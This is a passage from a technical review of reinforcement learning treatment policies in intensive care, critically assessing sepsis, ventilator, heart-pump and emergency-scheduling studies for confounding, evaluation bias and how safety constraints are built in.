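| Given a vasopressor | 32 of 80 die (40%) | 1 of 10 dies (10%) | 33 of 90 die (37%) |
| Not given one | 10 of 20 die (50%) | 9 of 90 die (10%) | 19 of 110 die (17%) |

Giving the drug to everyone would lead to 25 per cent of patients dying, compared with 30 per cent if nobody received it. But an algorithm that treats all 200 patients as one group has only the last column, where the drug appears to double the death rate. This makes giving it to nobody seem the best policy, with an expected mortality of 17 per cent.

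Jeter's team had also asked how well the AI Clinician's table of counts described real patients. Komorowski and colleagues replied with a simulation of 2.5 million virtual patients under the doctors' policy, which predicted a mortality of 22.47 per cent, against 22.5 per cent in the records. But the invented table would also pass this test, because simulating the doctors' policy from its last column gives 33 + 19 = 52 deaths, the correct number. The error appears only when somebody uses the table to predict the effect of a different policy.

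If patients with different degrees of illness share a state, a learned sepsis policy leans towards less fluid and less vasopressor for all of them. Liu's team found this bias in a policy they trained on 21,189 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III.

Liu and colleagues' remedy was to change how the algorithm groups the records. Ordinary clustering gives every measurement equal weight once the measurements are on the same scale. They first used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of measurements most closely related to another set of variables, in this case the treatment given, whether the patient was in shock and whether the patient died. They then sorted the records into 200 groups using the five strongest combinations. This separated patients in shock from the others more cleanly. Where a group still contained both kinds of patient, doctors had given them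 more similar doses of vasopressor, which suggests that the groups now captured more of the information doctors were using.

The method can recover a difference that the hospital recorded but the clustering blurred. It cannot recover one that nobody recorded. Some bias probably remained even in Liu's improved version, which estimated that the doctors' policy was no better than one that gave no vasopressors and almost no fluid. Few doctors would accept that estimate. The learned policy gave patients in shock the largest volumes of fluid more often than doctors had, so it was not biased against every aggressive treatment, but it recommended the highest vasopressor doses less often.

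Liu and colleagues also measured uncertainty by retraining on 100 resampled versions of the data. This produced a list of acceptable doses for each patient, which gives a doctor more options than a single recommendation. By this method, 69.9 per cent of the doctors' decisions were worse than the recommended ones, with 99 per cent confidence. That confidence is misleading if illness severity still biases the estimates, because all 100 resampled datasets contain the same bias. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that resampling cannot detect this bias.

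They also point out that the comparison can underrate doctors. The model represents a doctor as picking doses at random, with the frequencies seen in each group. In the invented group, real doctors direct the drug to patients in shock, and 52 patients die. If they gave it to the same number of patients at random, between 55 and 56 would die.

Unrecorded treatments cause a similar problem. If a hospital fails to record a dose, the algorithm attributes the patient's outcome to less treatment than the patient received. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) tested a method for estimating a policy's value when some actions are hidden, again on MIMIC-III sepsis records. It scored policies by organ failure, where lower scores are better. A standard estimator found little difference between always giving intravenous fluid (66.3) and never giving it (67.2). The new method estimated 62.1 and 68.6, with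 confidence intervals that did not overlap. Nobody knows which result is closer to the truth, but an assumption about incomplete records changed the result from no clear difference to a clear advantage for fluids.

### Whether the compared patients are alike

Epidemiologists' standard check for this kind of problem is *covariate balance*. They reweight groups of patients who received different treatments to correct for how doctors chose those treatments, then see whether the groups are similar in age, blood pressure and other characteristics.

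In the invented group, 89 per cent of the treated patients are in shock before reweighting, against 18 per cent of the untreated. Reweighting counts each patient as one divided by the probability of the treatment that he or she received. The 80 treated patients in shock each had a probability of 0.8, so they count as 100. The 10 treated patients without shock had a probability of 0.1, so they also count as 100. The same calculation gives 100 untreated patients with shock and 100 without. Half of each reweighted group is then in shock, which makes the comparison fair. If the analyst's model of the doctors' decisions leaves out shock, everyone in a treatment group gets the same weight and the imbalance stays at 89 per cent against 18.

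Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied this check to the version of the sepsis problem used in studies that followed the AI Clinician. They found that earlier studies of sepsis and ventilator policies had not reported the check. The newer sepsis studies, which use patients' measurements directly instead of sorting them into groups, had no model of the doctors' choices to test, so Spear's team built one.

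For each characteristic, they compared patients who had received different sequences of doses, a and b, using

$$\text{imbalance}=\frac{|\hat\mu_a-\hat\mu_b|}{\sqrt{(\hat\sigma_a^2+\hat\sigma_b^2)/n}},$$

where μ̂ is the reweighted average, σ̂² is its variance across patients and n is the number of patients. Researchers often accept values below 0.25. The sepsis data did not meet that standard, so the team also asked a more lenient question: did reweighting make the groups more alike than they had been without it? The table gives the number of four-hour steps for which it did, in patients held out from training.

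| Maximum number of decisions | Fluids and vasopressors | Fluids only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 13 | 2 | 4 |
| 18 | 2 | 4 |

With both drugs, reweighting improved the comparison for the first 8 to 12 hours of a treatment course that can last 72 hours. Limiting the choice to five levels of fluid helped, partly because more patients had received each treatment sequence.

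The failure may come from the data, the model or the check itself. With 25 options at each decision, there are 625 possible sequences after two decisions and 390,625 after four, so hardly any patients share the same one. The weights became so large that some calculations exceeded the range of numbers the software could store. The imbalance score seemed to improve at later steps because its denominator was growing faster than its numerator.

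Two common remedies for large weights made matters worse because balance no longer appeared to deteriorate, even though the reweighting had stopped having any effect. Clipping sets a maximum weight. After enough decisions, nearly every patient reaches that maximum, so everyone counts equally, as they would without reweighting. The other remedy divides by the sum of the weights, as weighted importance sampling does. Once only one patient has a given sequence of decisions, that patient's weight cancels out.

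Spear and colleagues conclude that either the sepsis studies have a high risk of bias or the usual measure of balance cannot assess such long series of decisions, but they can't tell which. Their model of the doctors' decisions was also far from perfect, so a better one might keep the groups balanced for longer.

They describe the check as a test for hidden confounding, but I think that goes too far, because an analyst can only compare recorded characteristics. On the hypothetical insulin ward with the untouched meal trays, the check would find perfect balance despite the confounding. Failing the balance check is therefore a good reason to distrust a policy's score, but passing it does not show that the data include the important differences.

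### Policies that copy the withdrawal of care

Doctors sometimes reduce treatment because a patient is dying and they have shifted to comfort care. Such a patient's vasopressor dose may be falling while their level of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, is very high. For patients whom doctors are still trying to save, guidelines call for more support when lactate is high. If the records do not show which patients were receiving comfort care, a program may learn to give less treatment as lactate rises.

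*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) calls this *toxic mimicry* and proposes a way to look for it. The paper compares two programs trained on MIMIC-III. MedDT predicts the doctors' doses from the patient's history, including previous doses. HCT-RL uses conservative Q-learning and has no access to previous doses. MedDT imitated the doctors much more closely and also scored slightly higher on fitted Q-evaluation (65.3 against 63.4).

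The main audit set every test patient's lactate readings to a single fixed value, left all other measurements unchanged and recorded how much treatment each program recommended. It repeated this for 15 values from low to very high. As the value increased, HCT-RL's recommended treatment rose steadily, by about 10 per cent in all. MedDT's fell by about 15 per cent and recovered only partly at the highest values.

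A second audit tested how the models responded to a drop in blood pressure, first alone and then with a rising heart rate and lactate. HCT-RL increased the vasopressor dose more steeply in the second case. MedDT responded almost the same way in both cases. On newer records from MIMIC-IV, it gave less vasopressor when all three signs worsened than when only blood pressure fell.

MedDT is useful evidence that a program can score well on standard measures while responding to an important warning sign in the wrong direction. It is less certain that comfort-care patients in the data explain this response, because Ren and Liao did not identify those patients and show that removing them fixed the problem. They also say that their data preparation follows Komorowski's, which Spear and colleagues describe as excluding palliative patients. Some may have been included anyway, or MedDT may have learned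 its response from something else.

The audit also has limits. The treatment measure in the lactate test combines fluids and vasopressors, so the result does not prove the abstract's claim that MedDT reduces vasopressors. A real patient's lactate also seldom rises while everything else stays the same. The dose-response results come from one training run of each program, and Ren and Liao built the program that passed. They present the audit as a screen that a policy should pass before anyone studies it in patients, which seems reasonable. The audit can show that a policy contradicts a guideline, but not that following the policy would save lives.

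### When the reward measures how ill the patient was

Severity can also affect the reward. Whether a sepsis patient survives 90 days depends on how ill the patient was at the start as well as on the treatment, and the same is true of disability after a stroke. Rhee studied this in the South Korean stroke registry, where a small apparent gain over doctors almost disappeared once the reward excluded the part of the outcome that could be predicted from the patient's initial condition.

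Rhee adjusted the parts of the reward one at a time to find the source of the gain. Adjusting only the final disability score lowered the estimate from +0.0101 to −0.0065, which made the policy look worse than the doctors. Adjusting the penalty for early deterioration as well raised it to +0.0025. This last step should not have changed a sound estimate, but it moved the result by 0.0090, nearly as much as the original gain.

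Rhee found that this change could be due to chance (p = 0.279). If so, chance alone can produce changes almost as large as the benefit the study first seemed to show. The original p-value of 0.0002 did not reflect this, perhaps because it came from 15 repeated splits of the same patients rather than 15 independent studies.

The gain of 0.0101 was also tiny, equal to about 0.06 of a point on the seven-level disability scale. The smallest change that would usually matter to a patient is one point, or 0.167 in Rhee's units. Disability after one year followed the same pattern, with a gain of +0.0133 (p = 0.001) that fell to −0.0004 after adjustment. A separate analysis without reinforcement learning found no significant difference between the treatments in how often patients had another ischaemic stroke.

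By Rhee's cautious estimate, the adjustment may also have removed up to 27 per cent of the real benefit, but adding that back still leaves a very small effect. The study is also a weak test of learning from a series of decisions, because 98.3 per cent of the recorded patient features stayed the same between the first decision and the second. The hospitals already followed the guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement. The result shows that one particular gain was unreliable, but reinforcement learning could still help where care varies more.

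Rhee developed a six-step checklist from the experience and applied it to three widely cited papers, including the AI Clinician paper and a 2024 sepsis study by Choi and colleagues that claimed an improvement of ten percentage points. None of the three reported fitted Q-evaluation, the first step, or adjusted the reward for the patient's initial condition. The missing adjustment seems more important to me, because fitted Q-evaluation produced the misleading gain in Rhee's own study and badly overrated the insulin policies trained on regrouped records.

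### Other hospitals

The AI Clinician's developers tested their policy on a second database, eRI, which held records of more than 3.3 million patients from many hospitals. Jeter's team questioned the quality of the data and calculated that an implausible 83.5 per cent of the patients had sepsis. The developers replied that the calculation left out 901,383 patients who had received no antibiotics or had no samples sent for testing. With those patients included, 107,450 of 1,030,013 had sepsis, or about 10.4 per cent.

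Past treatment records can be messy. In one database, norepinephrine prescriptions alone appeared under more than 10,000 different free-text labels. Many hospitals did not record the drug's infusion rate, so the researchers had to exclude those hospitals.

Testing a policy on other hospitals' records can reveal whether it depends on one hospital's patients or habits. It helps much less with confounding, since doctors everywhere tend to give more drugs to sicker patients. If a second hospital had the same 200 patients and doctors' habits as the invented example, the vasopressor would look just as harmful there. Ren and Liao's test on MIMIC-IV is a weaker form of external validation, because those records come from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III.

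In the OVISS study, published in *JAMA* in 2025, Kalimouttou and colleagues examined when patients in septic shock who are already on norepinephrine should start a second drug, vasopressin. They trained a policy on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals across the United States. The policy would have started vasopressin in 87 per cent of the test patients, while doctors did so in 31 per cent. Patients whose treatment agreed with the policy had lower odds of dying in hospital after adjustment for recorded differences (odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

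This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the AI Clinician. A single decision about when to start one drug is easier to compare across patients than a series of choices among 25 combinations. Severity also does not easily explain the result, because doctors tend to keep vasopressin for the sickest patients, which should make an early start look worse. But teams that started it early may also have been more attentive and done other things well, and hospitals do not record attentiveness. A trial that assigned the starting time at random would remove that doubt.

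### Tests with doctors

Another uncertainty is how clinicians respond to treatment recommendations, which *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) studied in an experiment based on the AI Clinician. The paper cites a possible fall in sepsis mortality from about 13 to about 5 per cent with models of this kind, but none of the trials in Frost's review tested that benefit.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gave critical care physicians AI advice on sepsis cases. Experts had rated the combinations on a grid of two treatments, and the highest-rated combination counted as the best decision. The researchers recorded whether each physician chose a plan that the advice mentioned, a neighbouring one or something else. They also compared how often physicians made the best choice with how often they would have done so by always following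 the advice. This design can detect when advice shifts a physician's decision without being adopted, which a count of accepted recommendations would miss. However, like the GLUCOSE study, this one judged decisions by expert opinion rather than patient outcomes.

Such experiments matter because a doctor's judgement is likely to be the main protection in any early trial of a sepsis policy, as it was in the RL-DITR trial. Doctors in that trial could check the effect of treatment in the next glucose reading, but *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* describes the effect of sepsis treatment on an individual patient as largely unknowable. A doctor who follows bad advice on sepsis may therefore never find out that it was bad.

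## Safety limits for sepsis, ventilator and heart-pump policies

A doctor may never find out that advice on sepsis was bad, so it makes sense to rule out the worst advice beforehand. Even when nobody knows the best dose, some doses are clearly dangerous, such as the maximum dose of a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) attributes many unsafe recommendations, including excessive doses and abrupt changes, to algorithms that overlook common-sense constraints. Several teams have since built explicit limits into policies for sepsis, mechanical ventilators and the small pumps that support a failing heart.

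### What an average limit allows

The standard way to write a limit is to give the policy a cost as well as a reward. The cost c counts something harmful, such as hours of low blood oxygen, and the designers choose the most they will accept, d. The policy then has to solve

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d.$$

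A policy can't offset this cost with a high return, as it can offset a penalty inside the reward. But the limit applies to an expected cost, which is an average over patients. Suppose the cost is the number of hours with oxygen saturation below 92 per cent, d is one hour and there is no discounting. Two invented policies each treat 100 patients:

| Policy | 97 patients | The other 3 | Average | Within the limit? |
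|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 hours each | 30 hours each | 0.9 hours | Yes |
| B | 1.1 hours each | 1.1 hours each | 1.1 hours | No |

Policy A passes even though 30 hours of low oxygen could kill or disable three people, while Policy B fails even though nobody has low oxygen for much more than an hour. Discounting can hide further harm. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an hour of low oxygen after the last of 18 decisions counts as only 0.9¹⁷, or about 0.17, of an hour.

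Designers can add a limit on the share of patients who suffer badly, for example by allowing no more than 1 per cent to spend over four hours below 92. Policy A would fail that test. This limit is harder to verify because it depends on rare events. As with severe lows in the RL-DITR trial, showing that fewer than 1 per cent of patients are affected would take 299 patients without a case.

### OGSRL and unfamiliar treatment

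*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies safety limits during training. Its method, OGSRL, uses 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III to model how sepsis patients respond to fluids and vasopressors. It then searches for the policy that performs best in that model while staying within the safety limits.

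Two of the three limits are physiological. Oxygen saturation should stay at 92 per cent or above, and urine output at 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour or above. The third limit uses a classifier called the guardian, which draws a boundary around the combinations of patient state and dose that appear in the records. Each step outside the boundary carries a penalty of 1. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) discourages unfamiliar doses, but a series of familiar doses can still lead to an unfamiliar state, so the guardian is meant to prevent unfamiliar states as well as unfamiliar doses.

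A limit on the average works better for the guardian than for hours of low oxygen. Each step outside the guardian's boundary counts as 1, so an expected total of 0.05 per patient, without discounting, means that at most 5 per cent of patients ever leave the boundary.

In the experiments, the policy without the guardian scored about 76 times as high as doctors on a measure of abrupt changes in fluid dose, and its decisions almost never matched theirs. Adding the guardian made the changes about as smooth as the doctors', and 55 per cent of decisions matched.

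Yan and colleagues' two main results are a 78 per cent cut in estimated mortality, from 6.32 to 1.38 per cent, and a 51 per cent increase in reward. Neither measures how often patients entered a dangerous state. For dangerous states, they report that the full method reduced low urine output more than any other policy they tested and ranked second for reducing low oxygen.

The reward is also an odd measure of benefit because it is 1 divided by the SOFA score, which rises with organ failure. Improving a patient's score from 2 to 1 adds 0.5 to the reward, while improving it from 12 to 6 adds only 0.08, although the second patient was in far more danger. The guardian did not improve every result, as adding it to CQL raised estimated mortality from 4.86 to 5.53 per cent. The higher figure may be more accurate, since estimates are least reliable for unfamiliar treatment.

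Yan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a policy that meets slightly tightened limits is safe and close to the best that the data can support. The proof depends on how well the model predicts patients' responses, and its error bound contains the factor

$$h^{\zeta}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N\,h^{2n+m}}}.$$

N is the number of records, n the number of measurements in the state and m the number of drugs. The bandwidth h sets how similar two records must be for the model to learn from one about the other, δ is the tolerated chance of error, and ζ describes how smoothly the data vary. With 13 measurements and two drugs, the exponent 2n + m is 28, so halving h without enlarging the second term would take 2²⁸, or about 268 million, times as many records. The guarantee holds as the number of records grows without limit, but it offers little assurance for a database as small as any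 hospital's.

The theorem about the guardian also appears to contain a mistake. It bounds the chance that the boundary includes unsupported treatment by exp(−2N²(α_c − α)), where α_c and α are two settings for the share of records left outside, but the proof gives exp(−2N(α_c − α)²). If the settings differ by 0.01 and the acceptable chance of error is 5 per cent, the stated bound requires 13 records and the proof's bound requires nearly 15,000. The team had enough data to meet either requirement, but the proof assumes that records are independent, and successive records from one patient are not.

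A more basic limitation is that the policy, the patient model, the guardian and the evaluation are all based on MIMIC-III data. The guardian checks whether doctors have treated similar patients the same way before, but it does not assess whether the treatment helped. If doctors often reduced vasopressors for dying patients, for example, doing so would fall inside the guardian's boundary.

### A filter that changes one decision in five

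A run-time filter, or shield, applies limits after training. In Diabeloop's simulations, software made real-time corrections by stopping insulin, although Yan and colleagues describe real-time correction as infeasible in medicine.

Zhang and Mi (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, combine constrained training with a filter. They took four rules from the 2021 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines and trained the policy with Lagrangian optimisation, which adds a penalty for breaking them. The penalty's weight, λ, rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is comfortably within it. After training, the filter checks every decision against the guidelines and changes those that fail. They tested the system on ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark derived from MIMIC-III.

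The trained policy had a violation rate of 22.88 per cent, the lowest of all the algorithms compared. The filter cut the rate to 0.41 per cent, a reduction of 98.2 per cent (the abstract gives 97.2). It changed about 21 per cent of the policy's decisions to do so.

So training on the rules did not make the policy follow them, and the filter provides nearly all of the protection. If the rates apply to each decision independently, a patient with 14 decisions would have a 96 per cent chance of receiving at least one dose that the policy did not choose, and about one such patient in 18 would still experience a violation.

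A filter that acts this often is effectively part of the treatment policy. The policy picks each dose as if it will also pick the later ones, but the filter often intervenes. The reported survival rate of 78.4 per cent is for the policy before filtering, not the combined system that would treat patients. It is also close to the 77.5 per cent survival rate in the AI Clinician's records, which came from the same database. A fairer test would train the policy with the filter in place and report survival for the two together.

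The filter's guarantee is easier to understand than OGSRL's because it doesn't depend on an estimate of long-term survival. But it does depend on accurate measurements, rules that suit the patient, and at least one available dose that satisfies every rule.

### Treatments that lead to a dead-end

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) limits how often a policy may choose treatments that are likely to lead to death. Avoiding a bad treatment requires only evidence that it tends to end badly, whereas finding the best one requires a good estimate for every option. The paper defines a *dead-end* as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. If a treatment leads to a dead-end or to immediate death with probability λ or more, a policy may choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. For example, if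 a treatment does so 80 per cent of the time, the policy may choose it no more than 20 per cent of the time.

Records do not label dead-ends, so the team estimates them by Q-learning with an unusual reward: −1 if the patient dies, 0 for everything else and no discounting. The optimal value Q_D(s,a) is then minus the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a, assuming the best possible care from then on. Fatemi and colleagues prove that a policy obeys their rule for every λ if

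$$\pi(a\mid s)\le 1+Q_D(s,a).$$

For example, if at least 70 per cent of patients would die after a treatment, Q_D is −0.7 and the policy may choose that treatment at most 30 per cent of the time. A second network, which receives a reward of 1 for survival and 0 otherwise, helps confirm each suspected dead-end.

On the records of sepsis patients, the method indicated that 12 per cent of treatments given to terminally ill patients had reduced their chances of survival, in some cases 24 hours before death. The networks also detected serious deterioration four to eight hours before doctors intervened.

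The proof assumes the exact value of Q_D, but hidden confounding can bias the estimate. In the invented group of 200 sepsis patients, doctors gave the vasopressor mainly to those in shock, so 37 per cent of the treated patients died, against 17 per cent of the others. If this were the only decision, the method would cap the probability of giving the drug at 63 per cent and of withholding it at 83 per cent. But the drug saves lives in this example, and the best policy is to give it to everyone.

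When data are scarce, Q-learning can overestimate a dangerous treatment's value, making the treatment look less dangerous than it is. Fatemi and colleagues note that this reduces false alarms but leaves more real dangers undetected.

The rule also fails for the sickest patients. If a doctor has 25 drug combinations to choose from and each offers less than a 4 per cent chance of survival, the caps add up to less than 1, so no policy can satisfy them. This makes the method better suited to warning doctors than to controlling a device. *Safety-aware explainable deep reinforcement learning for nephrotoxic medication management in critical care* (2026) uses it this way, in a program that gives early warnings when a patient's state crosses a safety threshold and advises against high-risk drugs, especially those that can damage the kidneys.

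### The AI Clinician's safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) presents part of a safety case for the AI Clinician. Three of the program's developers worked with safety engineers from the University of York. They followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method that traces each hazard in the hospital to a requirement on the model, and each requirement to evidence that the model meets it.

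The team looked for decisions that would be dangerous under almost any view of how to treat sepsis. They consulted clinical experts and the literature to define four hazards, which cover giving too little or too much of each drug.

| Hazard | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean blood pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 53.7% of 29,089 cases |
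| B | Mean blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| C | Mean blood pressure of 55 or less, and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 53.8% of 661 |
| D | Mean blood pressure of 75 or more, high pressure in the central veins and over 10 litres of fluid retained | Maximum fluid dose | 37.4% of 9,409 |

For each hazard, the team set a safety requirement that the program should avoid that decision for a patient in that condition. They varied the blood-pressure thresholds because no cut-off is generally accepted. The original AI Clinician made fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians for hazards A, B and D. The difference for hazard C was not statistically significant.

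Festor and colleagues then added a penalty of 30 points to the survival-based reward for every decision that matched a hazard and retrained the policy with Q-learning. They chose the size of the penalty by trial and error.

| Decision-maker | Unsafe decisions among 984,269 |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 (2.2%) |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 (2.0%) |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 (1.9%) |

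The retrained program made 12 per cent fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians, but less than 6 per cent fewer than the original program. Unsafe decisions remained because the policy still chooses a hazardous dose when the expected gain exceeds the fixed penalty of 30 points. All four hazards are defined by simple rules about recorded measurements, so a run-time filter could have blocked every one of these recommendations.

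The paper's claim that safety improved without much loss of performance relies on off-policy evaluation, which estimated a value of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the clinicians. These estimates are hard to believe. If survival scores 100 and death −100, as in the original AI Clinician, then (ignoring discounting) a value of 99.5 means that one patient in 400 would die under the original policy, and a value of 0 means that half of the clinicians' patients died. In the AI Clinician's records, 22.5 per cent of patients died.

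The counts of unsafe decisions are more reliable because they don't depend on predicting survival. However, the team counted them on the policy's training data, in situations that resulted from the clinicians' treatment. If the policy treated patients itself, it would encounter different situations, perhaps with different hazards.

Some of the clinicians' "unsafe" decisions were probably correct. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, but they acknowledge that some remained in the data. They also found that clinicians left low blood pressure untreated more often when patients had less organ failure, so they may have knowingly tolerated it in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Doctors also sometimes raise blood pressure on purpose after a brain haemorrhage. A filter for hazard B would block the right treatment for such a patient unless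 a doctor could override it.

The project left out two parts of AMLAS: testing in the hospital and data management, which includes checking that the data are balanced, accurate and complete. For the data, the team refers to the original AI Clinician paper. The argument for the retrained policy therefore depends on records that the team did not examine for this safety case. Festor and colleagues call their approach necessary but not sufficient.

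### Digital twins for heart pumps and ventilators

A *digital twin* is a computer model that predicts how a patient's body would respond to treatment. It lets researchers test a policy over a whole course of treatment without putting patients at risk, but the test's usefulness depends on where the model came from.

Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, developed a reinforcement learning policy for weaning patients off a small heart pump. The pump is inserted through a blood vessel and takes over some of the heart's work during cardiogenic shock, when the heart suddenly cannot pump enough blood. Care teams differ widely in how they wean patients, and if they reduce the support too early, the organs may again receive too little blood.

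The team's algorithm, CORMPO, penalises the policy for entering situations that are rare in the records and uses clinical knowledge to shape the reward. A large enough reward can outweigh this penalty, whereas OGSRL sets a separate limit on unfamiliar situations. Tumay and colleagues prove performance guarantees for CORMPO under assumptions they describe as mild. Compared with other offline algorithms on real and synthetic data, CORMPO earned 28 per cent more reward and scored 82.6 per cent higher on clinical measures. These results do not show that it would wean patients better than their care teams.

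The twin that evaluates the policy is a neural network trained on records of past decisions. If doctors mostly turned the pump down for patients who were already recovering, the network could learn that turning it down makes patients recover, and a policy that weaned everyone too early would score well. To rule this out, the twin would need a source of knowledge about the body other than those records.

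*Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy for setting ventilators, which push air into the lungs of patients who cannot breathe well enough alone. Too much pressure injures the lungs, and too little leaves the blood short of oxygen. The team trained the policy on 11,585 patients from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, with 994,080 hours of ventilation divided into two-hour windows. The policy chooses five settings, which have 13,440 possible combinations, so there are on average 37 windows per combination, before accounting for differences between patients.

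Their algorithm, T-CQL, adds the patient's recent history to CQL and penalises unfamiliar settings more heavily when the model is uncertain. For an uncertainty of u(s), the weight of the penalty is

$$\alpha(s)=\alpha_0\,e^{\beta u(s)}.$$

In the published training objective, u appears only in this weight, so training can reduce the objective by pushing u towards zero everywhere, which would remove the extra caution. The paper describes no safeguard against this and no test of whether u is high where the model predicts badly.

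The reward can also fail to penalize a temporary rise in driving pressure, the difference between the peak and baseline pressures in the airway. It gives 1 for survival to 90 days, −1 for death, and credit for any fall in driving pressure or the patient's severity score. If a policy raises driving pressure from 15 to 25 cmH₂O for a day and then returns it to 15, the loss and the gain cancel out, ignoring discounting, so the policy receives no net penalty for a day of potentially harmful pressure.

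The twins came from a simulator that team member Declan Bates and other researchers had developed and tested over many years. It uses equations for air flow, gas exchange and blood flow instead of learning from treatment records. Yu and colleagues generated 98 virtual patients from a range of lung and blood-gas values that they had calibrated on patients at Aachen University Hospital in Germany. Each policy had to keep arterial oxygen at 60 mmHg or above, carbon dioxide at 60 mmHg or below and peak airway pressure at 35 cmH₂O or below.

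| Policy | Fitted Q-evaluation | Twins within all limits |
|---|---|---|
| T-CQL | 0.87 | 47 of 98 (48.0%) |
| DeepVent, an earlier policy based on CQL | 0.79 | 34 of 98 (34.7%) |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 0.63 | 41 of 98 (41.8%) |
| Clinicians' policy, from MIMIC | 0.46 | 43 of 98 (43.9%) |

Fitted Q-evaluation scored all three learned policies above the clinicians, but on the twins two of them did worse than the clinicians, and DeepVent fell from second place to last. The team had used MIMIC for both training and fitted Q-evaluation, so they could find this only by testing on the twins. Part of T-CQL's score also looks doubtful. Its estimated mortality of 16 per cent would account for only 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68, so the other 0.19 must come from the intermediate rewards or overestimation.

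The evidence that T-CQL is safer than clinicians is weak, because it succeeded on only four more digital twins than the clinicians' policy did. Even if it succeeded on every twin that the clinicians' policy did, a difference of four would give p = 0.125. The published error of about one percentage point measures variation between runs, not the uncertainty from having few patients. More than half of the twins breached at least one limit under T-CQL, though there may have been no setting that satisfied all three limits for some of them.

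The comparison may be unfair to clinicians as well. The clinicians' policy came from American records, while the virtual patients resembled those in Aachen, where doctors often chose higher baseline pressures. A doctor treating one of these patients would also have had more information than the policy's inputs.

It is unclear how well the twins represent real patients. Yu and colleagues drew each twin from a range of plausible values, so most do not correspond to a real patient, although the paper describes them as twins of real patients. They cite earlier validation of the simulator but report no measure of how closely these 98 twins matched patients' responses to a change of settings. They also do not explain how a model of the heart and lungs supplied the policy's other inputs, such as kidney tests and blood counts. A convincing check would predict patients' blood gases after a change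 in ventilator settings, using only readings from before the change, and compare the predictions with the measured values.

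## Scheduling patients in an emergency department

In an emergency department, a decision about one patient changes how long the others wait. In *triage*, a nurse sorts new arrivals by urgency, usually on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Staff then repeatedly decide who sees a doctor next, which doctor they see, and who gets a bed. Researchers have trained reinforcement learning policies to make some of these decisions, but so far only in simulators.

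Bad scheduling can let an urgent patient get worse in the waiting room, or leave someone with a minor problem waiting all day because sicker people keep arriving. It can also treat two equally ill patients differently because one is older or harder to discharge. A policy that works well on an ordinary day may fail during a flu epidemic, when the department has no spare capacity to make up for its mistakes.

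### One doctor and four patients

Suppose one doctor has four patients waiting. One is urgent and needs 30 minutes, and three have minor problems and need 10 minutes each.

| Order | Urgent patient's wait | Minor patients' waits | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | 30 minutes | 0, 10 and 20 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Urgent first | 0 minutes | 30, 40 and 50 minutes | 30 minutes |

Shortest-first halves the mean wait but leaves the urgent patient waiting for half an hour. To compare the two orders, count each minute of the urgent patient's wait as w minutes of a minor patient's. Shortest-first then costs 30w + 30 and urgent-first costs 120, so urgent-first is better only if

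$$30w+30>120\quad\Rightarrow\quad w>3.$$

The threshold of three comes from the treatment times. Seeing the urgent patient before a minor one shortens the urgent patient's wait by 10 minutes and lengthens the minor patient's by 30. If the urgent patient needed an hour of treatment, the weight would have to exceed six. A reward that penalises waiting therefore favours quick cases unless the designers give urgency enough weight. Records of past care cannot supply that weight, so clinicians have to choose it.

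Always treating urgent patients first also creates a hazard. If another urgent patient arrived every half hour, the doctor would never reach the patients with minor conditions.

### A learned schedule against six simple rules

In *Improving Emergency Department Efficiency by Patient Scheduling Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Lee (2020) trained a policy to choose the next patient whenever a doctor, nurse, X-ray technician or CT technician became free. They used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the Q-value (expected cumulative reward) of choosing each waiting patient. The network's inputs include the mix of patients in the queue and each candidate's urgency, waiting time and next treatment.

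The simulator took its patient routes from 11,357 visits to a hospital in Seoul over two months. It used 11 common routes, which covered 77 per cent of the treatment processes, and left out the more unusual ones. The data did not include staffing, so Lee and Lee assumed three doctors, five nurses and one technician of each kind, based partly on interviews with an intern. The simulator did not include beds, and it kept each patient's urgency fixed, so it could not represent patients deteriorating while they waited.

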